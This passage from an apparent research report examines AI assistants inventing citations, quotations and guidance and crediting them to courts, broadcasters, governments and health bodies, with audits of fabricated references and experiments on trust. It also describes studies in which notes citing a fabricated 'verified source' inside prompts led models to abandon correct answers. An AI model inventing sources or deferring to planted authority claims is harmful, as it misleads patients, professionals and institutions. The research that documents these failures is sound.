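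Sanctions on lawyers can also have only a limited effect on the total, because people representing themselves account for 59% of the US entries. They have no licence to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*. If the threat of discipline deters lawyers, cases involving lawyers should fall relative to those involving self-represented litigants, provided that both groups use similar tools and face similar scrutiny.

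No central body collects the figures needed to compare court sanctions for invented rulings. Bloomberg Law's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* proposes that the US courts report all AI-related sanctions in aggregate, which would show where courts impose them and how severe they are. To learn whether sanctions deter people from citing invented rulings, researchers would also need to check random samples of filings, including those nobody has challenged, before and after courts in some districts adopt heavier penalties.

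## Public bodies, official reports and the scientific record

Judges and opposing parties have reason to look up the rulings cited in court, so they catch many invented ones. Few people have a similar reason to check a chatbot's account of the news, a consultant's footnotes or the reference list of a journal article. False references in these sources can appear under the name of a broadcaster, a government or a journal and reach people who have never used a chatbot.

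### Answers about the news

The BBC found Gemini's error about vaping in a study of four assistants: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. As Owen describes, the BBC gave them access to its website, asked them questions about the news and had its journalists review the answers. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that the journalists found significant issues in 51% of the answers and at least some issues in 91%. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations the assistants attributed to BBC articles, 13% were altered or did not appear in the article, which is the closest of the four figures to a rate of invented content.

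The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then repeated the test on a larger scale with the BBC. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants in late May and early June 2025, translating them where necessary. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added opinions of its own. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%:

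| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini raises both averages a good deal. Without it, about 34% of answers had a significant issue and 18% had a significant sourcing problem.

The study's category of sourcing problems is broader than false attribution because it includes answers that gave no source. The reviewers also recorded a narrower problem, incorrect or unverifiable claims about where information came from. Typically, the assistant wrote "according to" a named broadcaster and then linked to a different organisation or to nothing. The reviewers found such claims in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. These figures are probably the closest published measure of how often assistants falsely attribute information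 to named institutions, although they include unverifiable claims as well as false ones.

The wording of the questions may have caused much of it. Each began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and EBU suggests that Gemini followed it only by mentioning the broadcaster, without using its pages. People who ask questions without naming a broadcaster might see far fewer of these phrases. But people do ask chatbots what the NHS or the tax office says about something, and those questions also prompt the chatbot to cite a named institution.

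When the BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity's answer included a quotation from a Birmingham City Council spokesperson about measures to support employees. The BBC article it cited does not contain the quotation, and the reviewers could not find it anywhere else. Gemini, citing a White House page, told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered "fentanyl-related items". According to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. Gemini also described a view on bird flu as the consensus of "the BBC News and other health authorities", wrongly presenting a broadcaster that reports medical advice as a health authority.

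Perplexity found nothing on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to GPB, he had not. Many institutions say nothing about most subjects, so an assistant that treats the lack of a statement as a denial could falsely attribute denials to any of them, even with a perfect search.

Among the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% still had significant problems with it, ranging from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. The BBC's earlier figure of 13% was a share of quotations rather than answers, so comparing the two does not show whether the assistants improved.

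A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's own set of answers from each round. The share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. Chance would not easily produce a fall of 14 points, and it happened even though the second round used only free products and the first included some paid ones. However, the questions changed between rounds, and most of the improvement was in areas such as context and opinion. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems on BBC questions stayed at about 47%. The assistants also refused a smaller share of questions, down from 3% in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the larger study.

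The reviewers worked for the organisations whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU was campaigning for stricter rules on AI companies when it published the results. That does not make the ratings wrong, and anyone can check whether a quotation was invented. But "significant issue" is a judgement, and nobody rated human-written news summaries by the same rules. The 45% figure is therefore stronger evidence that the assistants had a problem than it is a measure of how they compare with journalists working under time pressure.

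EBU and its members said in 2025 that they wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that in July 2026 EBU was still making its case with a study from the previous October. The models in that study are now about a year and a half old. The share of people who use chatbots for news has grown from 7% to 10% in the Reuters Institute's annual surveys.

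Documented cases of chatbots inventing guidance and attributing it to a regulator or tax authority are much harder to find than cases of invented quotations from news articles. One likely reason is that nobody collects them. A broadcaster can have its journalists grade chatbot answers about its own stories, but a taxpayer who is misinformed about the rules in a private conversation may never find out.

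### Government and consultancy reports

An invented reference becomes harder to spot once it is in an official document. In May 2025 the White House published the "Make America Healthy Again" report on the causes of chronic disease in children, from a commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS checked the report's more than 500 citations and reported that seven of the works did not appear to exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety credited to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, who said she had not written it. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a text marker that OpenAI's products add to citations. The marker is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a related tool for at least some of the references, but it cannot show who did or which sentences came from a model.

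The White House blamed formatting problems and released a corrected version. The journal Science reported that Trump officials played down the fake citations, and the health department said the substance of the report had not changed.

The second well-known case of 2025 involves a report by the consultancy Deloitte. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the firm about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other obligations. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published review credited nonexistent works to real scholars. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a Federal Court case about Robodebt, an earlier scheme that unlawfully raised debts against welfare recipients. Rudge considered this worse than the false academic references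 because it misstated the law to a government that was relying on the review.

In October 2025 the department replaced the review with a version without the quotation and the references to nonexistent works. In the new version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to prepare the review. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, and the department kept the review's findings and recommendations.

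Both governments defended a document by saying that its conclusions still held without some of its sources. That may well be true, but if a finding holds equally well without a source, the source was not supporting it, and the original readers had less evidence than it appeared from the footnotes.

A World Bank paper on obesity trends contained at least 14 fake references, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). In January 2026 Craig Guildford, then chief constable of West Midlands Police in England, told Members of Parliament that Microsoft's Copilot was the source of his force's reference to a football match that never took place. The force had cited the match in material supporting a decision to keep fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv away from a game in Birmingham. Copilot had invented an event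 rather than a statement by an institution, but the police presented it to others as intelligence.

Publication in a government report also makes a false reference harder to detect. Someone who later cites the American health report for a claim about adolescent anxiety will be citing a genuine official document, so a check that the source exists will pass. Only a reader who looks up the paper that the report attributes to Keyes will discover that it does not exist.

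### Estimating inventions in research papers

Researchers have measured false references far better in academic publishing than in government, because papers list their sources in a standard form and large databases record which papers exist. The counts that follow cover citations of academic papers in general, so they provide little direct evidence about citations of institutions' own documents.

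The largest estimate comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three preprint servers where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

Their software first looked up each cited title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. A language model then removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and tidied titles the software had read badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched for the remaining titles on Google Scholar.

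Many references that fail all these steps are perfectly real. The databases have gaps, and authors have always made typing errors. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not try to decide which individual references were invented. They measured how often references went unmatched before language models came into wide use and treated the later increase as the number of inventions. In simplified form:

invented references ≈ (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before) × number of references

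If 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, then 14,000 of every million references are now unmatched, about 4,000 more than at the earlier rate. In this example, the method can give each unmatched reference a probability of about 29% of being invented, but it cannot identify which ones are.

The unmatched rate was steady until late 2022, rose in 2023 and climbed most steeply from the middle of 2024. By August 2025 the estimates were:

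| Collection | Invented share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

These monthly figures add up to 12,738. The total of 146,932 invented references for 2025 is partly a projection, because Zhao and colleagues assumed that the trend would hold until December. Nearly two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample of papers, so the total is sensitive to any error in that sample.

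The method depends on the baseline staying flat. The unmatched rate would have risen even without AI if authors had begun to cite more very recent or obscure works that the databases lacked. That is unlikely to explain most of the increase, because its timing fits the spread of chatbots and AI search tools, and because the rate on arXiv was higher in fields, and in individual papers, whose language showed more signs of AI-assisted writing. The correlation across fields was moderate (0.44).

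Other features of the method lower the estimate. A reference with a real title passes the check even if everything else in it is wrong. An invented title also passes if several papers have already cited it, because Zhao and colleagues accepted consistent citation on Google Scholar as evidence that a work exists. The count is therefore most likely to miss invented references that other authors have copied.

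If a medical paper cited an invented safety notice from a drug regulator, the step that removed non-academic entries could easily have excluded that citation. The figure of 146,932 should therefore not be read as including false references to guidelines, official statistics or government reports, and nobody seems to have made a comparable estimate for those.

### Who the inventions credit, and who lets them through

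Most of the affected papers contain only a few unmatched references among many sound ones. The share of arXiv papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Authors seem to be accepting lists of references suggested by a model, most of them real, without checking each one. These authors tended to have published less before 2023 and to work alone or in small teams.

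When an invented reference named an identifiable scholar, that scholar had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than scholars named in comparable real references. This fits Claude's false attribution to Andrej Karpathy and is some evidence, from actual use, that models attach invented documents to names that appear often in their training data. Again, though, the names belonged to people rather than institutions.

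Screening catches some invented references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that the share of invented references reached 2.2%, about four and a half times the rate in accepted manuscripts. They estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references submitted to arXiv still get through. The moderators do not audit reference lists and probably reject such papers for other faults.

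Peer review did not do much better. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there, even though editors and reviewers had seen the papers and the authors had had another chance to read their reference lists. The figure covers only preprints that journals later published, and it again relies on a statistical estimate to separate invented references from real works missing from the databases. But the estimate would have to be very wrong for peer review to have removed most of the invented references.

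When a published paper cites an invented work, Google Scholar can create an entry for it, because it includes works that appear only in other papers' reference lists. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that correspond to no real publication. An author who searches for a suspicious title may find one and take it as confirmation that the work exists. Future models trained on papers that cite these works may also learn the invented titles, though Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

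A scholar who is falsely cited can sometimes discover the error. In *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, Naddaf and Quill describe how Google Scholar notified the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac that a dental journal had cited him. He did not recognise the reference, whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Their analysis for Nature suggests that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI.

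### The Lancet audit and clinical guidelines

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University began a separate audit after a journal told him that a citation in a manuscript he had polished with an AI tool could not be traced to a source. MedPage Today's *'Tip of the Iceberg'* (2026) describes how he and his colleagues scanned nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and February 2026. They compared each reference with the record for its PubMed identifier, the number that the US biomedical index assigns to an article. If the two did not match, they searched four databases for the cited work and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it.

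A May 2026 letter to The Lancet reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The Lancet audit found a trend similar to that reported by Zhao and colleagues, but a much lower rate. In early 2026 it found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.015% of references, given an average of about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues put the share in PubMed Central at 0.27% several months earlier, almost twenty times as high.

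Most of the gap probably arises because Topaz and his colleagues could check only references with a PubMed identifier, so they excluded the 23% without one. A paper that does not exist has no identifier, so it could enter their count only if its entry carried another article's identifier. In Seifi and Seyfi's test of chatbots, more than half of the invented references had no identifier of any kind. Most inventions should therefore be among the excluded 23%. Zhao and colleagues may also have counted some real but unindexed works as inventions, which would widen the gap.

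The Lancet audit identifies particular references that a publisher can correct, while Zhao and colleagues estimate how many fabricated references there are in total. Neither study can prove that a model wrote any given reference. Practical Neurology notes that the Lancet audit could not determine causes, which might include deliberate misconduct and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) as well as careless use of AI. The auditors tested how often a flagged reference was really fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed.

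Publishers had corrected very little by the time of the audit. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained in the literature uncorrected, which implies that publishers had acted on about 45 of them. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that none had been corrected or retracted. Topaz's figure is safer because it is more specific, and it matches Retraction Watch's figure of over 98% as of February 2026. Many of the papers were only months old by then, and their publishers may not have known about the false references. The figure shows how rarely anyone had found these references before the audit, but it doesn't measure how publishers respond once they are told.

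Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of journals in the JAMA group, argued in a commentary on the audit that any paper with a fabricated reference should be retracted. Topaz would retract only papers whose conclusions rest on the fabrications, such as one in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be invented. Of the flagged papers, 91% had only one or two fabricated references, and he thinks many of those were honest mistakes. His position seems more proportionate to the damage, since an invented source for a passing remark doesn't change a trial's results. But Bauchner and Rivara's rule would give authors a much stronger reason to check their references.

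The audit's most serious warning is about clinical guidelines. The panels that write them rely heavily on review articles, which had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers. Topaz told MedPage Today that, in further analysis, his team was finding fabricated citations in systematic reviews and in guidelines themselves.

Topaz did not name a guideline, and others cannot check his statement until his team publishes the analysis. His statement is the only evidence so far, because there appears to be no public case in which a named guideline made a recommendation because of a reference that a model had invented. How much such references matter will depend on where they appear. A panel that follows a strict method has to extract patient numbers and outcomes from every trial it counts, which it cannot do for a trial that does not exist. The danger is greater in background sections, in guidelines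 written quickly by small societies, and where a panel takes a statement from a review without opening the cited paper.

If a real guideline contained an invented reference, a chatbot could still report the guideline's advice accurately and attribute it to the right medical body. The false reference would be in the guideline itself, and none of the chatbot tests described so far would check for it there.

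### Requests for documents that never existed

Institutions also have to deal with requests for documents that chatbots have invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose archives historians use heavily, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples of what users have looked for: the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository. Neither exists, though both sound like something the Red Cross might run.

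The ICRC slightly overstates the problem when it says that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists, since models do decline some questions. Its practical advice does not depend on that claim. It directs readers to its online catalogue, which is the source of record for what the archive holds, and to published scholarship that cites the archive accurately.

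The ICRC also says that a missing document does not mean it is withholding information. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK raised a similar concern in the EBU study, after assistants produced links to NRK pages that had never existed. NRK pointed out that on a divisive subject, a dead link can make it look as though the broadcaster has removed a story without explanation. The same suspicion could be more damaging to the ICRC, which holds records of wars and prisoners.

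Sarah Falls, who is in charge of researcher services at the Library of Virginia, told Vergano that the library estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Only some of these questions contain invented citations, so 15% is not the share of requests for nonexistent records. The estimate also comes from a single library, and staff may not always be able to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote an email.

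Falls explained that staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist. A published book should appear in some catalogue, so a librarian can stop searching if it appears in none. A letter or court paper may exist only as a single copy in a box that nobody has described in detail, so an empty search result does not prove that the record is fictitious. An archivist may spend hours searching in vain for a record after a user got the reference from a chatbot in a few seconds.

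The library plans to ask researchers to check their sources before writing and to disclose when a reference came from AI. It will probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. That limit would apply to everyone, including a historian with a correct reference to a badly catalogued document. At first, the historian's request looks much the same as a request for a document that a model made up.

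## Judging the harm: what an institution's name adds

A wrong dose can injure a patient whether or not the chatbot credits it to the NHS. To measure what the name adds, a researcher would have to show people the same wrong answer with and without it, and compare how many act on it:

added harm = severity × (share who act with the name − share who act without it)

The result is negative if the name makes people more careful. The formula also leaves out harms that occur even when nobody follows the advice, such as fines on lawyers and the hours archivists spend looking for invented records.

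Naming a real institution may make a false claim more harmful for several reasons. Readers may trust the answer more and check it less, professionals may feel bound to obey the institution, the institution may lose credibility, and other AI models may accept the claim because of its supposed source. The evidence for these effects is uneven, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Whether readers trust the answer more

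People who can't judge a claim themselves often judge its source instead. According to *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, government health agencies have traditionally seemed authoritative because people associate them with expertise, professional responsibility and public accountability. In its February 2025 report on chatbots, the BBC said that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a trusted brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. The BBC was relying on internal research, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the evidence is.

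Published experiments mostly test citations rather than institutions' names. In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 2025). Some participants saw no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to pages picked at random from those found for other people's questions. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

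These citations were numbers in brackets, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over the number, which they did for about one cited answer in ten. They rated the other answers without seeing the source, so an institution's name cannot have influenced those ratings. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the comparison of zero, one and five citations treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten.

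Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. For nine set questions, participants read answers taken from the AI summaries in Google's search results. They trusted the answers more and were more willing to share them when references were included, and it made no difference whether the links were valid or invented.

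When Li and Aral looked at each question separately, however, references raised trust significantly for only three: inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI. They had no significant effect for universal healthcare or adult vaccine schedules, the two questions closest to medical guidance. References may still raise trust in health answers, because a small effect is harder to detect in one question than in all nine together, but the overall result is not enough to show that they do.

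For an experiment published in October 2026 as *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a screenshot of one exchange about gardening, mathematics or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct medical answer gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the incorrect one gave 500 mg. Some answers came with source labels, some with a rating of the chatbot's confidence, some with both and some with neither.

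Source labels did not raise trust significantly compared with no label. They did so only compared with showing the chatbot's confidence as a percentage. Across the three subjects, participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 versus 3.78 out of 5), so they may have had little doubt for a source label to remove.

The conversation format may make false information more believable. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, 405 people rated the credibility of health texts from 1 to 5. False texts averaged 2.56 when they appeared as a chatbot conversation and 2.17 as an online article, while true texts scored about the same in both formats. Naming an institution may therefore add less credibility to a chatbot's answer than to an unsigned web page.

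Readers can also miss a source line. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults short nutrition texts written by ChatGPT. About half the texts had a note underneath saying so. The note did not change people's ratings, and only 41.5% of those given it noticed it. The note disclosed the use of AI rather than naming a health authority, but a reference at the foot of an answer may go unread in the same way. A phrase such as "the NHS warns" at the start of a sentence is much harder to miss. Attributions without a formal reference may therefore influence readers most, and tests are also most likely to overlook them.

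Together, these experiments are evidence that citations have a small effect on trust. They do not show how much a particular institution's name adds, because none of them gave people the same answer with and without an institution's name.

### Whether they check it less

A named source gives the reader something to check, which is a serious objection to the idea that naming one makes an error worse. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that answers without references are hard for patients to assess, but also warns that invented references create a false sense of legitimacy. Anyone who doubted Gemini's sentence about vaping could have looked at the NHS website. If Gemini had called vaping a bad way to quit smoking without citing the NHS, the same reader would not have known where to start checking.

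How much this helps depends on how often people check. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, only 39 said they never verify answers, and 14 said they always do. The rest said they sometimes do. Ding and colleagues recorded what people did and found that they checked 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or 9.8%. Even that figure is generous, because they counted moving the mouse over a citation as a check, whether or not the participant opened the page. The two results are compatible, since 42% of the participants who saw citations checked at least one.

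Participants who checked a citation also tended to trust the answer less. People who already doubt an answer may be more likely to check it, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the result, or an irrelevant web address may create the doubt. Even when participants had checked random citations, their trust in the answer averaged 7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73 for answers with no citations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

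Li and Aral's experiment suggests that references increase checking, at least a little. People who saw answers with references clicked more and spent longer on the task than people who saw the same kind of answer without them. But participants who trusted the answers more spent less time on them. A reference may therefore prompt some readers to look further while reassuring others that they don't need to.

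Whether the name does more good than harm depends on which effect is larger. Let f₀ be the share of readers who follow a wrong answer without a source, f₁ the share who follow it when it names one and they do not check, and c the share who check and discover the error. The name reduces the number who follow the answer if

f₁ × (1 − c) < f₀, or equivalently c > 1 − f₀/f₁

Suppose 50% of readers follow the unsourced answer, and the name raises this to 55% among those who do not check. The name then reduces harm overall if more than about 9% of readers discover the error. The 9.8% in Ding and colleagues' experiment would barely be enough, and only if every glance at a web address exposed the mistake. If the name increases trust by less, less checking is needed to offset it.

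When Chris Rudge found invented references in Deloitte's report to the Australian government, every later reader benefited. But a patient talking to a chatbot alone has nobody else to catch the mistake, and a correction in one conversation does not reach the next patient who gets the same answer.

### Whether professionals feel bound to obey

A patient can ignore a health authority's advice, but some professionals are expected to follow it. A judge who believed that an invented ruling from a higher court was real would have to follow it. False attributions are probably especially dangerous for people who are expected or required to follow the institution named.

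*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2025), the one experiment here that tested this, found the opposite. Its participants were 61 women who were community health workers in rural Rajasthan. They belong to a workforce of nearly a million who support mothers and newborns across India, often with limited training and little supervision. Each woman read four mocked-up chatbot answers and said whether she would follow them. About half the answers were wrong.

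The researchers varied who the chatbot seemed to speak for. One version gave plain information. Another described what most local health workers do, a third told stories about a colleague, and a fourth displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Chatbot's voice | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
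| Plain information | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most colleagues do | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| A colleague's story | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department guidelines | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The workers followed wrong advice 8% of the time when the chatbot credited it to the health department, and 55% of the time when it credited nobody. They were no less willing to follow correct advice credited to the department, so by the formula at the start of this section, the department's name prevented harm.

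The likely explanation is that the workers knew what the department recommends. Wadhwa and colleagues took the questions from the government's training material, so a false attribution contradicted something the women had learned. One worker said she already knew the right answer, but spotted the mistake because the official style made her slow down and compare. The chatbot that told stories about colleagues had the opposite effect. Workers found it friendly and reassuring, and accepted almost everything it told them.

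This protection will probably fail when the professional does not know the real guidance. One of the women accepted wrong advice about a missed vaccine, attributed to a colleague, partly because she thought it might be an update she had not been trained on. A professional could mistake an invented safety notice from a regulator for an update in the same way, and knowing the old rules would not help her detect it. A newer worker said she would rather rely on the department's guidelines because she did not yet know her colleagues. People like her may respect the institution most and also be the least able to notice that it never issued the guidance.

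The groups were small. The department's version also had a stiffer style than the others, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the tone. Still, the fall from 55% to 8% is far larger than any effect of citations on trust in the other experiments. Given this result, it would be a mistake to assume that an official name always makes an error more dangerous.

### Whether the institution loses credibility

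False attributions may harm the institution as well as the reader. The ICRC and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK both worry that people will suspect them of hiding documents that never existed. An error can also harm the institution even if the reader never discovers it. Someone who believes Gemini's account of NHS advice and later sees the NHS recommend vaping may conclude that the service keeps changing its position, and take its next piece of advice less seriously.

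The size of this effect is unknown. When Warren and colleagues told participants that the chatbot's answer was wrong, trust in the chatbot fell sharply, by an average of 1.4 points on a five-point scale among those who had seen a confidence indicator. The effect of the different labels also disappeared. But the researchers did not ask about trust in the sources the chatbot had displayed. Participants may have blamed only the chatbot, in which case their trust in the institution would not have changed.

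Researchers could test this directly by crediting the same wrong answer to the NHS for half the participants and to nobody for the other half. They would then tell both groups that the answer was wrong and measure trust in both the chatbot and the NHS. They would also need a group that never learns of the error, because that is more common outside a laboratory.

### Whether other models accept the claim

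Models now read web pages, documents and one another's output before they answer, so a false attribution from one model can become evidence for the next. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the supposed source affects which claim a model believes. They gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or organisation, such as a date of birth. The models chose between the two versions, first without sources and then with a source attached to each table. The influence of the sources is the change in probability:

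source preference = P(answer, with sources) − P(answer, without sources)

Every model preferred a claim with a source to one without. When both claims had sources, the overall ranking put government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The agencies and newspapers were invented, so a name that sounded like a government agency was enough to raise a source's ranking without a real agency's record behind it.

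Most of these models would therefore tend to favour a false claim wrongly credited to a health ministry over a correct post by an unknown person. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse this preference, which makes copied errors a separate danger. Several minor websites that repeat an invented recommendation could outweigh one official page that gives the real one.

*Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, September 2026) found a much larger effect, though its prompts named no institution. Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that each model had answered correctly and added a note attributing a different answer to "the verified source". Seven of the eight models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro, abandoned between 45% and 88% of their correct answers. In the five open models, the most tentative wording changed the fewest answers, and calling the source verified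 changed the most.

Most of the models were less easily swayed when the same wrong answer came from a user who claimed to be an expert. To find out why, Kumar and Chopra looked for patterns of internal activity linked to endorsement by a source and by a user, and removed them one at a time. In three open models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by 11 points at most. The two patterns were less distinct in their effects on agreement with users. In OLMo 3.1, removing the source pattern reduced that agreement about as much as removing the user pattern did.

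Developers already train models not to agree with users merely to please them. The results suggest that such training may leave deference to sources largely intact, so testers should measure deference to users and deference to sources separately. Some deference to sources is desirable, because a model that ignored every outside source could not correct its own mistakes. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models with the authority pattern removed could still make good use of correct sources.

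AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts published in June 2026, is often relevant to the same question but harder to interpret. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) paired true and false claims with real and fabricated citations and gave them to seven models. A judge model, given each claim's truth value, labelled each response as a hallucination (plausible but factually incorrect) or not. Averaged over true and false claims, any citation raised the error rate in every model. The worst combination was a true claim with a fabricated citation, which raised the error rate by 3 to 22 percentage points compared with true claims that had no citation.

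Khurana and colleagues describe this as a failure under the pressure of authority, but a model that defers to citations should accept more false claims and reject fewer true ones. With a fabricated citation, Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini instead made 15 to 22 points more errors on true claims and 7 to 14 points fewer on false ones. Both changes make sense if these models treated a dubious citation as a reason to doubt the claim. In the two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini, citations increased errors on false claims as well, by up to about 5 points, which is closer to what we would expect from deference.

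Prestige made almost no difference in AuthorityBench. A fabricated citation to a leading journal had about the same effect as one to an obscure journal, and the effect did not rise or fall steadily across the four prestige levels in any model. Schuster and colleagues, however, found that models favour newspapers with larger circulations. Both results can be right, because Schuster's models had to choose between two sources with little other information, whereas AuthorityBench presented one citation at a time. Models may respond more to the presence of an authority than to which authority it is. In that case, naming the NHS would add little to a phrase such as "official guidance".

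Citations had the smallest effect on legal claims, which is mildly reassuring given the number of invented rulings in court filings. Among citation formats, opening the sentence with "According to" and the source was the riskiest or second-riskiest in five of the seven models, and many false attributions take that form.

Sometimes a document's style is enough to make a false claim credible, without any citation. In a study published in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026, Omar and colleagues inserted one false recommendation into real hospital discharge notes, the summaries doctors write when a patient goes home. They also tested health myths from Reddit and short clinical cases written by doctors. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* reports that the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, an announcement from Mount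 Sinai, the researchers' own institution, mentions nine leading models and more than a million prompts.

Mount Sinai gives the example of a note that told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, which several models accepted as ordinary medical guidance. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models were more easily misled by doctors' notes than by social media. That comparison does not isolate the effect of authority, because the notes and the Reddit posts contained different claims. Models may have learned that common myths are false because people have often debunked them online, but nobody had debunked a sentence the researchers had just made up.

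Omar and colleagues also rephrased claims using various kinds of faulty argument. According to *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, most of these made the models less likely to accept a false claim, but an appeal to authority made them more likely to. Of the reasons to think a name adds harm, its effect on other models has the best experimental support, although no experiment described here compared real institutions' names.

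### From trust to injury

All the evidence about people so far concerns ratings, clicks and stated intentions, which are several steps away from an injury. The reader has to believe the answer, act on it, and suffer harm that nobody prevents, and fewer people reach each step. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on warnings about health information from chatbots, found that people trusted a model's general qualities, such as its competence, more than they were willing to rely on it or follow its advice.

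None of the medical audits or experiments described in this reference documents a patient injured by advice that a chatbot falsely credited to an institution. They tested answers and did not follow patients, so they were not designed to detect such injuries. ChatGPT's baclofen error arose in a test by pharmacists, who recognised it, so the harm was only potential. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* also presents unsafe self-treatment and delayed care as potential harms.

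Such an injury would also be hard to recognise. A hospital might record an overdose without recording the conversation that led to it. Even with the conversation, investigators would have to show that the patient would not have followed the same advice without the institution's name. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that such injuries do not happen, but it means nobody can say how common they are. Harm to users is much better documented in law, because courts publish the sanctions.

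### Weighting errors by the harm they could do

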